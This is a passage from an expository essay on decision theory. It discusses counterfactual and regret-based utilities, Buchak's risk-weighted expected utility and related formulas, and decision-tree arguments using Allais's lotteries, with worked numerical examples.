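Someone can also accept ethical actualism and violate separability. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize, you are equally likely to open either, and you care only about whether you actually win. You would still want to know whether the right-hand box contains the prize, because if it does, you will lose if you open the left one.

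Your beliefs violate fact–counterfact independence. The probability that you open the left box and find nothing is 1/4, and the probability that the right box would give you the prize is 1/2. Under independence, the probability that both are true would be 1/8, but it is 1/4 because the prize must be on the right whenever the left box is empty. By Bradley and Stefánsson's theorem, nobody with these sensible beliefs can have desirabilities that are expected utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson take this as strong evidence that expected utility theory isn't the correct theory of rationality.

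A defender of Savage can object that the suppositions here, "I open the left box" and "I open the right box", are choices, not states. If the states are instead the possible locations of the prize, opening either box has an expected utility of half the prize's value, and the chooser can calculate this while believing there is only one prize.

Bradley and Stefánsson could answer that a dependence remains. "If the prize is on the left, I will win" and "if the prize is on the right, I will win" can't both be true when you open only one box. But these conditionals depend on each other only because you don't know which box you will open. Given that you open the left box, the first is true and the second is false. Savage's theory evaluates each option separately and doesn't need a probability that you will choose it.

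They consider the objection that the result depends on how they define expected utility, and call it half-true. Applying the formula only to fully specified outcomes would narrow the result without removing it. And if we exclude every case in which facts and counterfacts affect each other's value, the theory no longer covers the Allais and Diamond cases. This is a fair reply to someone who wants expected utility to be a completely general theory. But the hospital's beliefs caused no trouble, so the box example gives no further reason to think the hospital's preference is rational.

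Centring is also open to question. Bradley and Stefánsson accept centring for reasoning about evidence but doubt that it holds for chance events. When a tossed coin lands heads, it isn't obvious that it was already bound to land heads if tossed. The simple version of their model also assumes that there is always a fact about what would have happened. Whether to make that assumption became a central question in a separate dispute in statistics.

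### Utility on potential outcomes

In statistics, a patient's **potential outcomes** are the results that would follow from each available treatment. We see only the one for the treatment she receives. A standard utility depends on the treatment d and its result, while a counterfactual utility ũ(d; y₀, y₁) also depends on the result of the treatment not given. It can express the principle of doing no harm, for example by counting a death caused by a new drug as worse than a death the drug would have prevented.

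Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, ask whether such preferences are coherent. They let a person rank probability distributions over the treatment, all the potential outcomes and the patient's characteristics. Her ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if it orders the distributions by the expected value of some counterfactual utility. The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to a larger set of outcomes.

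A further axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes, represents ethical actualism in the model. It requires the person to be indifferent between two distributions if they involve the same treatment and the same kind of patient, and give each actual result the same probability. With this axiom, the utility becomes a standard one.

A person who cares about what would have happened can violate the independence axiom if we look only at what did happen. In a version of Allais's choices, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so the axiom requires the same ranking in both pairs. But if an outcome also includes which option the person chose and what the other would have paid, getting nothing is a different outcome under each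 option. The axiom then doesn't apply, because it requires the same thing to be mixed into both options.

This is a form of redescription, and a critic can make the usual complaint that the axioms hold because they have less to apply to. But they still rule out some things, including a proposal by Gelman and Mikhaeil to repair counterfactual utilities.

### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, apply a "do no harm" utility to a choice between two guns with one bullet each. The default gun has six chambers and the alternative has seven, and you must spin the cylinder and fire once at yourself. You survive with probability 5/6 if you keep the default gun and 6/7 if you switch. Switching scores 0.5 if it saves your life, −1 if it kills you and 0 if it makes no difference. If the two spins are independent, the probabilities are:

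| | Would live with seven chambers | Would die with seven chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with six chambers | 30/42 | 5/42 |
| Would die with six chambers | 6/42 | 1/42 |

The expected score for switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under the rule, you should keep the gun that is more likely to kill you.

The answer depends on how the two results go together. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also treats them as independent, but suppose we leave this open and let k be the probability that switching kills you. Switching raises your overall chance of survival by 1/42, so it saves you with probability k + 1/42. The expected score is then

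0.5 × (k + 1/42) − k = 1/84 − k/2,

which is negative whenever k is above 1/42. Independence makes k equal to 5/42.

Gelman and Mikhaeil call the rule incoherent. One solution is to return to a standard utility, but that gives up the principle of doing no harm. They prefer to treat each potential outcome as a probability of survival. Switching then raises everyone's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7 and harms nobody, and the score is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

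They justify this on the grounds that the result of a spin isn't a fact about the player. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes. The current one fails for the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails for the one-seventh who have a different, independent condition. The numbers are the same as in the spin case, but switching would kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. They accept that someone might have a reason not to switch. The distinction between chance and facts about a person isn't always clear, though. If a company will lose either the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by six or those whose numbers are divisible by seven, the result is fixed for each customer, but it may still make sense to treat it as chance.

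Koch and colleagues reply that the utility suits some decisions and not others. They imagine a judge who can release defendants or impose cash bail. Without bail, 5/6 would avoid rearrest, and with bail 6/7 would. If the outcomes are independent, bail causes the rearrest of 5/42 of the defendants, and a judge may give more weight to the harm of state coercion than to the crimes bail prevents. But a standard utility can also favor release if it includes a penalty for bail itself greater than 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest, so the example doesn't show that the judge needs a counterfactual utility.

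Their objections to the repair are stronger. The original utility was defined only for life and death, coded as 1 and 0, and there are many ways to extend it to probabilities. One extension scores switching as 0.5 × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁), which agrees with the original whenever both outcomes are 0 or 1. Substituting y₀ = 5/6 and y₁ = 6/7 gives −1/21 again. With two options and one kind of patient, Gelman and Mikhaeil's version recommends whichever option has the better survival rate, so the penalty for harm has no effect.

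The repaired rule also violates the independence axiom on the larger set of outcomes. Suppose switching is certain to save you in case P and certain to kill you in case Q. The rule gives switching a score of 0.5 in P and 0 in Q. With a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of Q, you have a 60% chance of survival with the default gun and a 40% chance if you switch, so switching also scores 0. But since switching scores higher in P than in Q, the independence axiom requires this mixture to be better than a certainty of Q.

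Even after the repair, the penalty for harm can still reverse a decision when one treatment must go to a mixed group. Suppose a new drug raises the chance of survival by 20 points for half the patients and lowers it by 12 points for the others. Average survival rises by 4 points, but the score is ½ × 0.5 × 0.20 − ½ × 0.12 = −0.01, so the drug is rejected. Gelman and Mikhaeil also explain why the original utility is unsuitable for roulette, whereas Koch and colleagues mostly observe that it is unsuitable. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as Koch and colleagues' paper, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Gelman says he hopes the paper will clear up the issues, but that he still doesn't see the appeal of such utilities and has never thought "regret" made sense.

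### Regret and circular preferences

Regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, uses a counterfactual utility of this kind. The value of an option depends on what it pays and on what the alternative would have paid. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, express the rule as a single sum. You prefer one lottery to another if

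Σ g(u(x) − u(y)) × Prob(x, y)

is positive, where x is what the first lottery pays and y is what the second pays. The function g gives a loss the same weight as an equal gain, but with a minus sign. If g(r) = r, this is expected utility. Regret enters when g gives large gaps more than their proportional weight.

Suppose g squares each gap and keeps its sign, utility is money in hundreds of pounds, and each lottery has a separate draw. Comparing L1 with L2 gives 0.33 × 1² − 0.01 × 24² = −5.43, so you choose the certain £2,400. Comparing L3 with L4 gives 0.1122 × 1² + 0.2178 × 25² − 0.2278 × 24² = 5.02, so you choose L3, as in Allais's preferences. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan prove that regret can produce this pair of choices only if, for some gains, g gives one large gap more weight than the combined weight of two smaller gaps that add up to it.

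The same feature can make preferences circular. Here the three states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| B | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| C | £20 | £0 | £10 |

A beats B by £20 in one state and loses by £10 in the other two. With squared gaps, the win counts for 400 and the two losses for 200 in total, so you prefer A to B. In the same way, you prefer B to C and C to A. All three prospects offer the same chances of the same prizes, so someone who cared only about those chances would be indifferent between them.

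If every lottery has its own independent draw, regret theory avoids cyclic preferences only if g(r) is proportional to aʳ − a⁻ʳ for some number a. Each lottery then has a score, the average of a^u divided by the average of a^(−u), and the lottery with the higher score is preferred. With a = e^0.1, or about 1.105, L2 scores 121.5 against 116.6 for L1, and L3 scores 6.7 against 6.4 for L4, which is Allais's pattern again. But it is odd for a theory of regret to rank lotteries by scores that don't depend on the alternative.

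This doesn't help with A, B and C, whose payments depend on the same states. For any a greater than 1, a single gap of £20 still counts for more than two gaps of £10. Koch and colleagues restate a theorem that preferences are transitive under every possible correlation only if ũ(d; y₀, y₁) = u(y_d) + h(y₀, y₁), where h doesn't change when we swap the two outcomes. The h term adds the same amount to both options, so the choice depends only on expected utility.

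### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise the same problem for medicine in *Counterfactual Harm*. In their hypothetical example, doctors can give a patient with latent tuberculosis no treatment, weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics. The outcomes rank from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1: death (probability 1/6) | 4: latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
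| Strong antibiotics | 2: extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (1/2) | 5: cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | 3: multiple-drug-resistant tuberculosis (5/6) | 6: cure without side effects (1/6) |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments if at least as many patients would do better as would do worse. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, however the outcomes under the two options are correlated. The same range applies to weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. So she moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics, so she then moves back to no treatment. If she instead uses the ranks of the outcomes as utilities, every treatment has an expected utility of 3.5, and her preferences can't form a cycle.

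Koch and colleagues answer that the doctor should compare all three treatments at once, using a utility that depends on all three potential outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are independent and she scores each treatment by adding its probabilities of beating each of the other two. Giving no treatment scores 40/36, strong antibiotics 36/36 and weak antibiotics 32/36. The ranking is no longer circular, but it puts giving no treatment above strong antibiotics, although strong antibiotics win 21/36 to 15/36 when she compares only those two. Whether she should treat the patient then depends on whether she includes weak antibiotics in the comparison, even if the pharmacy doesn't have them.

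They also point out that the pairwise preferences are transitive on the larger set of outcomes, because "strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" are different items. This is correct, but a doctor needs a ranking of treatments. The example is less damaging to counterfactual utilities in general, because Sawant and Stensrud's rule counts only how many patients do better or worse, so it gives the difference between death and drug-resistant tuberculosis the same weight as the difference between a cure with side effects and one without.

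### What data can show

The hospital knows who would have got the kidney if the coin had landed the other way, because it made the plan. A doctor rarely knows what would have happened to a patient on a different treatment. A trial can show how many patients survive on each treatment, but nobody takes both treatments in the same circumstances, so the trial can't show how many would survive on one and die on the other.

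In the gun example, survival rates of 5/6 and 6/7 allow k, the probability that switching kills you, to be anything from 0 to 6/42. The expected score for switching can therefore be anywhere from 1/84 to −5/84, and even unlimited trials with each gun wouldn't determine its sign. Researchers can calculate such limits and choose the option with the best worst case, but Koch and colleagues note that this can be overcautious or fail to produce a recommendation.

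Koch and colleagues quote the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the whole approach "dangerously misguided". In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue that counterfactual judgments of harm and judgments based only on experimental results always agree in uncontroversial settings. If so, doctors can ignore the unobservable quantities in those settings.

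There is one class of counterfactual utilities that we can always estimate. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, propose restricting attention to utilities that are a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome:

ũ(d; y₀, y₁, …) = u₀(d; y₀) + u₁(d; y₁) + …

The average of an additive utility depends only on how often each treatment succeeds, not on how the outcomes correlate. Additive utilities are provably the only counterfactual utilities whose expected value we can always calculate from the success rates alone. A person with an additive utility may care about what would have happened, but not about the combination of actual and counterfactual results, which the "do no harm" rule depends on.

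An additive utility always ranks two options the same way as some standard utility. Suppose surviving the roulette is worth 1, but you subtract r whenever you would have survived with the other gun, whether or not you survive with your own. The seven-chamber gun is then worth 6/7 − 5r/6 and the six-chamber gun 5/6 − 6r/7. The difference is (1 + r)/42, so for any positive r you choose the safer gun, as you would if you cared only about surviving.

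With three or more options, additive utilities can make the ranking of two options depend on how well a third would have worked. Suppose surgery always cures a patient, but a doctor values it at 1 if a certain drug would not have cured the patient and at 0 if it would have. Waiting cures half of all patients and is worth 1 when it does. If the drug works for a quarter of patients, surgery is worth 3/4 on average and waiting 1/2, so the doctor prefers surgery. If the drug works for three quarters of patients, surgery is worth only 1/4 and she prefers to wait. She can estimate all these values from ordinary trials.

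## Formulas that evaluate the whole distribution of outcomes

A counterfactual utility changes the value of each outcome to reflect what might have happened instead. Another approach gives each outcome a fixed utility and replaces the average with a formula that scores the whole distribution, meaning the possible outcomes and their probabilities. This suits someone who wants a guarantee before the draw but doesn't care afterwards how close she came to losing. Economists have proposed many such formulas since about 1980. They differ in which relations among outcomes can matter and which parts of the independence axiom they give up.

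### Weighting each improvement

There are two ways to calculate an ordinary expected utility. The usual one multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. The other, set out in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼, and utility equals dollars. You are sure of $1, with a ½ chance of at least $1 more and a ¼ chance of $2 beyond that. The total is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2, the same as the usual average.

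Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, makes one change to this second method, which is to apply a function r to each chance before multiplying. Order the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pⱼ be the probability of getting xⱼ or something better. The **risk-weighted expected utility** of the gamble is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the gamble above is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375. This r is convex: it gets steeper as p increases, so an extra percentage point of probability is worth more to her when the improvement is already more likely. Buchak defines risk aversion as having a convex r.

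The economist John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982. Economists now call it **rank-dependent utility** because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the others. According to *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026), the two theories are formally identical, but Quiggin described how people choose, while Buchak describes how they may rationally choose. Buchak also derives the probabilities from the person's preferences, whereas Quiggin took them as given.

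Ranking the outcomes prevents an error in earlier proposals, which applied a function to the probability of each outcome separately. If you square each probability, £100 for certain is worth 100, but a coin toss between £100 and £101 is worth only ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101 = 50.25, even though it pays at least £100. With Buchak's formula and r(p) = p², the toss is worth 100 + ¼ × 1 = 100.25.

To apply the formula to Allais's tickets, let utility equal pounds and let r(p) = p^1.3. L1 pays at least £2,400 on 99 tickets and £2,500 on 33 of them, so it is worth

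0.99^1.3 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.3 × 100 = 2,368.8 + 23.7 = 2,392.5.

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p^1.3 | 2,392.5 | 2,400 | 591.6 | 590.4 |
| r(p) = p² | 2,363.1 | 2,400 | 272.3 | 277.4 |

The first row shows Allais's pattern. The extra £100 adds £23.70 to the value of both L1 and L3. The one additional losing ticket lowers the value of L1 by £31.20, because it takes away certainty, but lowers the value of L3 by only £22.50, because it reduces the chance of winning from 34% to 33%. The extra £100 is therefore worth the risk only in L3.

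The second row shows that caution alone doesn't produce Allais's preferences. With r(p) = p², the extra £100 raises the riskier lottery's value by only £10.90, while the losing ticket lowers it by £47.80 in L1 and £16.10 in L3, so a person with this r takes the safer lottery both times. If utility equals pounds and r is a power of p, Allais's choices require an exponent between about 1.16 and 1.37 with these prizes. If the larger prize were £2,600, the person with r(p) = p² would have Allais's preferences too.

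Buchak also uses a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin to argue that a concave utility function can't explain all caution. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she is. If a concave utility function alone explains this, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money, which hardly anyone would do. Someone with r(p) = p^1.3 and utility equal to dollars refuses the smaller bet but accepts the larger one if the possible gain is more than about $1,462.

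Stefánsson and Bradley credit such theories with separating a person's attitude to risk from how much she wants the goods. For example, the gambler who refused to risk his one copy of a book can have a utility curve that is flat after the first copy, and r(p) = p.

### The separability that remains

Rank-dependent utility keeps separability for **comonotonic** prospects, which put the states in the same order from worst to best. If tickets 35–100 pay £3,000 in both L1 and L2, they are the best tickets in both lotteries, so raising their prize to £5,000 in both can't change which lottery is better. But in Allais's choices, tickets 35–100 pay more than ticket 1 in L1 and less than ticket 1 in L4. The order of the tickets changes, so separability for comonotonic prospects doesn't apply.

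Buchak states the axiom in terms of trade-offs, using a theorem from Köbberling and Wakker (2003). In her example, someone chooses between an extra $10 if a fair coin lands heads and an extra $20 if it lands tails. The values below are for a person with utility equal to dollars and r(½) = 1/3, so the worse outcome counts twice as much as the better one.

| Extra $10 on heads | Extra $20 on tails | Value of the first | Value of the second |
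|---|---|---|---|
| Heads $10, tails $150 | Heads $0, tails $170 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Heads $110, tails $150 | Heads $100, tails $170 | 123.3 | 123.3 |
| Heads $10, tails $50 | Heads $0, tails $70 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Heads $110, tails $50 | Heads $100, tails $70 | 70 | 80 |

In the first two rows, going from $0 to $10 on heads and going from $100 to $110 on heads both make up for the same loss on tails. Under expected utility theory, the two improvements are therefore worth the same amount and must make up for the same losses everywhere. The third and fourth rows violate this requirement, called **unrestricted tradeoff consistency**. Buchak requires consistency only between comonotonic prospects. Heads is the worse side in the first three rows and the better side in the last, so this person satisfies her axiom.

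Buchak compares this to redistribution. Someone might approve of taking $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not of taking $20 from the worst-off to give $10 to the best-off. The two transfers involve the same sums at different places in the distribution.

A similar result holds for lotteries with known probabilities. Abdellaoui, in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem*, replaces the independence axiom with two weaker conditions. One requires consistent trade-offs between probabilities, and the other is **stochastic dominance**, the usual name for Allais's condition that a lottery is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of prize.

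Under maximin, the most cautious rule, only the worst outcome matters. In Buchak's formula, this means setting r(p) to 0 for every p below 1. A coin toss for £1 million is then no better than a coin toss for £100, since either can pay nothing. Easwaran avoids this by letting r go to infinity as p approaches 1, for example with r(p) = −log(1 − p). The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so an agent compares the worst outcomes first, but the other outcomes have finite weights and can break ties. If utility equals pounds, the chance of £100 counts for about 69 and the chance of £1 million for about 693,000, so the agent prefers the toss for £1 million.

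### Why no risk function favours the coin toss

We can also write Buchak's formula as a weighted average of utilities. The weight of each outcome is r(chance of doing at least that well) minus r(chance of doing better). In L1, with r(p) = p^1.3, the weights are 0.013 for £0, 0.750 for £2,400 and 0.237 for £2,500. Such weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so the value of a prospect lies between the utilities of its worst and best outcomes.

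Suppose giving the kidney to Ann has utility 10 and giving it to Bob has utility 8. The toss is then worth 8 + r(½) × 2, which can't exceed 10. If both gifts have utility 10, the difference that r multiplies is zero, so the toss is worth exactly 10. The hospital is then indifferent between the toss and either gift, however cautious or bold the hospital is. Diamond's preference requires a formula that isn't this kind of average.

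### Formulas that multiply probabilities together

Expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by one probability. A formula that is quadratic in probabilities gives a value φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes and multiplies it by both probabilities:

V = Σ φ(x, y) × P(x) × P(y),

where the sum includes every ordered pair and every outcome paired with itself. You can think of this as running the lottery twice and scoring the two results together, although only one draw will take place.

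Let φ be 10 when the same patient gets the kidney both times and 14 when a different patient gets it each time. If Ann's chance is p, the value is

10p² + 10(1 − p)² + 2 × 14p(1 − p) = 10 + 8p(1 − p).

An outright gift is worth 10, a fair coin is worth 12, and a coin that favours Ann nine times in ten is worth 10.72. The formula therefore yields Diamond's preference and gives a value for a biased coin.

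In *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991) derive such formulas from an axiom called **mixture symmetry**. If two lotteries are equally good, a 90% chance of the first and 10% of the second must be as good as a 10% chance of the first and 90% of the second. They prove that, for lotteries over money, a continuous ranking that respects stochastic dominance and satisfies this axiom must satisfy betweenness in one region and follow a quadratic formula elsewhere, though either region can be empty.

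Some quadratic formulas are also rank-dependent. If φ is the utility of the worse of the two outcomes, the formula gives the same values as Buchak's with r(p) = p². It values a single coin toss for £100 at £25, because the chance of winning on both of two tosses is ¼. This version can't yield Diamond's preference, because the worse of two results can't be better than the best possible result. To satisfy stochastic dominance, Chew and colleagues require that φ never fall when either outcome improves. This would prevent φ(Ann, Bob) from being higher than the value of both sure gifts, so to have Diamond's preference, the hospital has to give up stochastic dominance as applied to its own ranking of the outcomes.

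Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replace that condition with one about people. If nobody prefers the second of two lotteries and somebody strictly prefers the first, society must prefer the first. Each person still maximises expected utility, and only society's ranking is quadratic. In one version for two people, society's score is

A(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are their expected utilities and A is at least 0 and less than 1. As A approaches 1, the ranking approaches the utilitarian one.

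This formula gives plausible answers to Harsanyi's examples about how long each patient would live. Let A be ½ and measure utility in extra years of life:

| Years gained with the kidney | Give it to Ann | Toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 12, Bob 10 | 72 | 90.5 |
| Ann 30, Bob 10 | 450 | 275 |

The hospital tosses a coin when doing so loses one year of life on average, but gives the kidney to Ann when a toss would lose ten. But this result depends on whether we can compare Ann's gain with Bob's and on where we set the zero point of the scale.

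The formula also leaves out some moral concerns. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, the rescuer's plan X, which saves both people or neither, and plan Y, which saves one or the other, both score 0.75. A plan that is certain to save only Ann scores 0.5. The formula therefore gives a higher score to equal chances, but it can't rank X above Y for its equal outcomes, or Y above X for guaranteeing a survivor, because the score depends only on each person's expected utility.

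Epstein and Segal reasonably reject extending mixture symmetry to three equally good lotteries. Under the extended axiom, swapping the chances of two of the lotteries while the third's stays fixed would make no difference. Suppose the three lotteries are "Ann", "Bob" and "Bob" again, with chances of ½, ¼ and ¼. Swapping the first two chances reduces Ann's total chance from ½ to ¼. If that change made no difference, no coin toss could be better than an outright gift.

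### Machina's local utility functions

In 1982, Machina took a more general approach by assuming that the value of a lottery changes smoothly with its probabilities, without specifying a formula. A smooth curve looks almost straight close up. In the same way, people who use a smooth formula rank small changes to a lottery almost as if they were maximising expected utility. The utility function that describes this ranking is the **local utility function**, which can differ between lotteries.

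For a quadratic formula, the local utility of an outcome x is twice the average of φ(x, y), weighted by the probability of each y. If Ann is certain to get the kidney, the hospital's local utility is 20 for Ann and 28 for Bob, so it wants to move some of her chance to him. With a fair coin, both local utilities are 24, so it has no reason to move any chance between them. The hospital behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who always favours the patient with the lower chance.

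Machina's method gives up independence but keeps many useful results. If every local utility function rises with money, the person never prefers a stochastically dominated lottery. If every local utility function is concave, she dislikes any change that spreads out the prizes without raising their average. Allais's preferences are possible if the local functions are more concave for better lotteries. The method covers many relations among outcomes but doesn't explain why any of them should matter. Chew and colleagues also want axioms, because axioms show how far a theory departs from expected utility.

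### Mean and variance

Investors often score a prospect by its mean and its variance, which is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the mean. Variance measures spread less crudely than Tom's rule, which used the gap between the best and worst prizes, but the resulting score has the same fault. Suppose someone's score is the mean minus 0.01 times the variance, with prizes in pounds. Getting nothing for certain scores 0. A free coin toss that pays £300 on heads and nothing on tails has a mean of £150 and a variance of 22,500, so it scores 150 − 225 = −75. He turns down the toss even though it can't leave him any worse off.

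Using the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, doesn't solve this. A free one-in-ten chance of £1,000 has a mean of £100 and a standard deviation of £300, so someone who values gambles by their mean minus their standard deviation will refuse it.

The variance rule is another quadratic formula, with φ(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − 0.005(x − y)². Raising x by a pound adds 50p to the first term, but once x is more than £50 above y, it adds more than 50p to the penalty in the second. The rule therefore never favours a dominated prospect if no two possible prizes are more than £50 apart. With larger gaps it can, because its local utility function falls as a prize rises beyond £50 above the mean.

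Expected utility theory can justify evaluating all prospects by their mean and variance only if the utility of money is quadratic, according to *Elementary proof that mean–variance implies quadratic utility* (2011). But a concave quadratic curve eventually turns down. If u(x) = x − 0.001x², for example, £500 has utility 250 and £600 has utility 240. The other way to reconcile the two theories, described in *Mean-Variance Utility*, is to restrict the prospects under consideration.

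### Weights that depend on the prize

Chew and Epstein (1989) distinguish two ways of weakening the independence axiom while keeping transitivity, one of which retains betweenness. **Weighted-linear utility**, which the economist Soo Hong Chew developed, belongs to that group. It gives each outcome a weight w as well as a utility u, and the value of a lottery is

Σ P(x)w(x)u(x) ÷ Σ P(x)w(x).

Suppose getting nothing has weight 2, every other prize has weight 1, and utility equals the prize in pounds. L1 is then worth 240,900 ÷ 101 ≈ 2,385 and L2 is worth 2,400. L3 is worth 82,500 ÷ 167 ≈ 494 and L4 is worth 81,600 ÷ 166 ≈ 492. L2 therefore ranks above L1 and L3 above L4, which is Allais's pattern again. The score used earlier for Savage's gambles is also of this type, with $0 weighted 21 times as heavily as either other prize.

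A lottery's score depends on how heavily each outcome is weighted relative to the others. Independence fails because lotteries can have different total weights. L1 has a total weight of 101 and L2 has 100, so the 66 tickets they share contribute different amounts to the two scores and don't cancel. Betweenness still holds because a lottery has value v exactly when Σ P(x)w(x)[u(x) − v] = 0, and if two lotteries satisfy this equation for the same v, so does any mixture of them.

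The economist Faruk Gul's theory of **disappointment aversion** uses almost the same equation, but gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery's value v, so we have to solve for v. The earlier version of disappointment compared each prize with the lottery's average prize. If disappointing outcomes have weight 2, Allais's four lotteries get the same scores as before, because only £0 is disappointing.

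The two theories differ on a coin toss between £2,400 and £10,000. With the weights above, weighted-linear utility gives the average, 6,200. In Gul's theory, £2,400 is disappointing, so the toss is worth (2 × 2,400 + 10,000) ÷ 3 = 4,933. The £2,400 counts more heavily here than in L1 because the toss also offers a much larger prize. Gul's theory gives up independence but keeps betweenness, for the same reason as Chew's.

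### Objections to Buchak

A rank-dependent formula can satisfy betweenness only if it reduces to expected utility. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, consider this a serious fault in Buchak's theory. They think that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to choosing between them at random. Suppose your r(p) is p² and your utility equals pounds. You value £25 for certain and a coin toss for £100 equally. If another coin decides which of these you get, you have a ¼ chance of nothing, a ½ chance of £25 and a ¼ chance of £100. This is worth

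(¾)² × 25 + (¼)² × 75 = 18.75,

so you would give up £6.25 to avoid leaving the choice to a coin. As Chew and colleagues point out, a rank-dependent person is risk-averse exactly when mixing two equally good lotteries never makes her better off.

Someone who shares Buchak's view can reply that the mixture really is a worse prospect. Unlike the sure £25 it can pay nothing, and its average of £37.50 is lower than the coin toss's £50. This is a good reply if you care about the whole distribution, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the second coin only chooses between two acceptable results. (Whether such preferences cost money over a series of choices is a separate question.)

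Williamson and Bottomley also object that, in Buchak's theory, attitudes to risk can't depend on the stakes. With r(p) = p^1.3 and utility equal to pounds, someone needs a possible gain of £1.46 to risk £1 on a coin toss, and a gain of £1.46 million to risk £1 million. A concave utility curve would make her more careful with the million, but Buchak's own distinction implies that this would reflect how much she values money rather than her attitude to risk. Weighted-linear utility can weight small wins and losses equally and weight losing one's home more heavily.

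Another objection is that r is just pessimism, since a person might give extra weight to the worst outcome because she believes she is unlucky. Buchak answers with an axiom called strong comparative probability. If you would rather get the better of two prizes if it rains than if it snows, you must have the same preference for every such pair of prizes, whatever you get in other weather. Together with the other axioms, this gives each event a fixed probability that doesn't depend on how good the event would be for you. A pessimist who expects the worst of every bet could still make the same choices as a cautious person, but we can explain the cautious person's choices without attributing unstable beliefs to her.

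Buchak says r describes how a person structures the pursuit of her aims, and is neither a belief nor a desire. Two people can assign the same utility to any given sum of money and agree on every probability, yet one may prefer to secure a moderate amount while the other accepts a small chance of a fortune. In Buchak's view, neither is mistaken about how to get what she wants, because their beliefs and desires don't settle which option to choose.

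A defender of expected utility will say that the question isn't open, because a rational person takes the average. Buchak thinks the burden of proof is on the defender, since r(p) = p is only one of many ways to combine values and probabilities. This is a fair reply to someone who treats averaging as part of what it means to pursue goals sensibly. As Easwaran explains Buchak's view, pursuing goals sensibly requires only that every possible improvement count in a gamble's favour, not that it count in proportion to its probability. But the defender can also argue from separability, and the point about the burden of proof doesn't answer that argument. Buchak has to persuade the defender that the value of an improvement can depend on its place in the distribution.

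Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, objects on different grounds that the orthodox theory can already accommodate every preference Buchak's theory can. If so, a new theory has to be justified by how well it explains those preferences. Redescribing the outcomes poorly explains the preference of someone who only wanted a guarantee before the draw.

Buchak could answer Bradley and Stefánsson's complaint about Diamond's preference by including the fairness of the coin toss in the outcomes. This wouldn't weaken her account of caution, because Bob's fair chance still matters after the coin has landed, whereas a guarantee may matter to a cautious person only while she is choosing.

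## Arguments from sequences of choices

A cautious person who wants a guarantee only at the time of choosing runs into trouble if she learns part of the result before she chooses. Clara follows Buchak's formula with r(p) = p^1.3 and utility equal to pounds, so she has Allais's preferences, ranking L2 above L1 and L3 above L4. Suppose the organiser draws the ticket and tells her whether it is one of tickets 1–34 before asking her to choose.

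### The Allais tickets as a decision tree

| What Clara hears | Choosing between L1 and L2 | Choosing between L3 and L4 |
|---|---|---|
| "It's 35–100" | £2,400 either way | Nothing either way |
| "It's 1–34" | £2,400, or the gamble Q | £2,400, or the gamble Q |

Q pays £2,500 on 33 of the 34 tickets and nothing on the other. Decision theorists draw problems like this as trees that branch at each chance event and each choice the agent makes. Clara's two trees differ only on the branch for tickets 35–100, where she has nothing to decide. If she ignores that branch once she knows that none of those tickets was drawn, she must choose the same way in both trees. Taking the £2,400 both times gives her L2 and L4, and taking Q both times gives her L1 and L3, so neither gives her the pair she wanted, L2 and L3.

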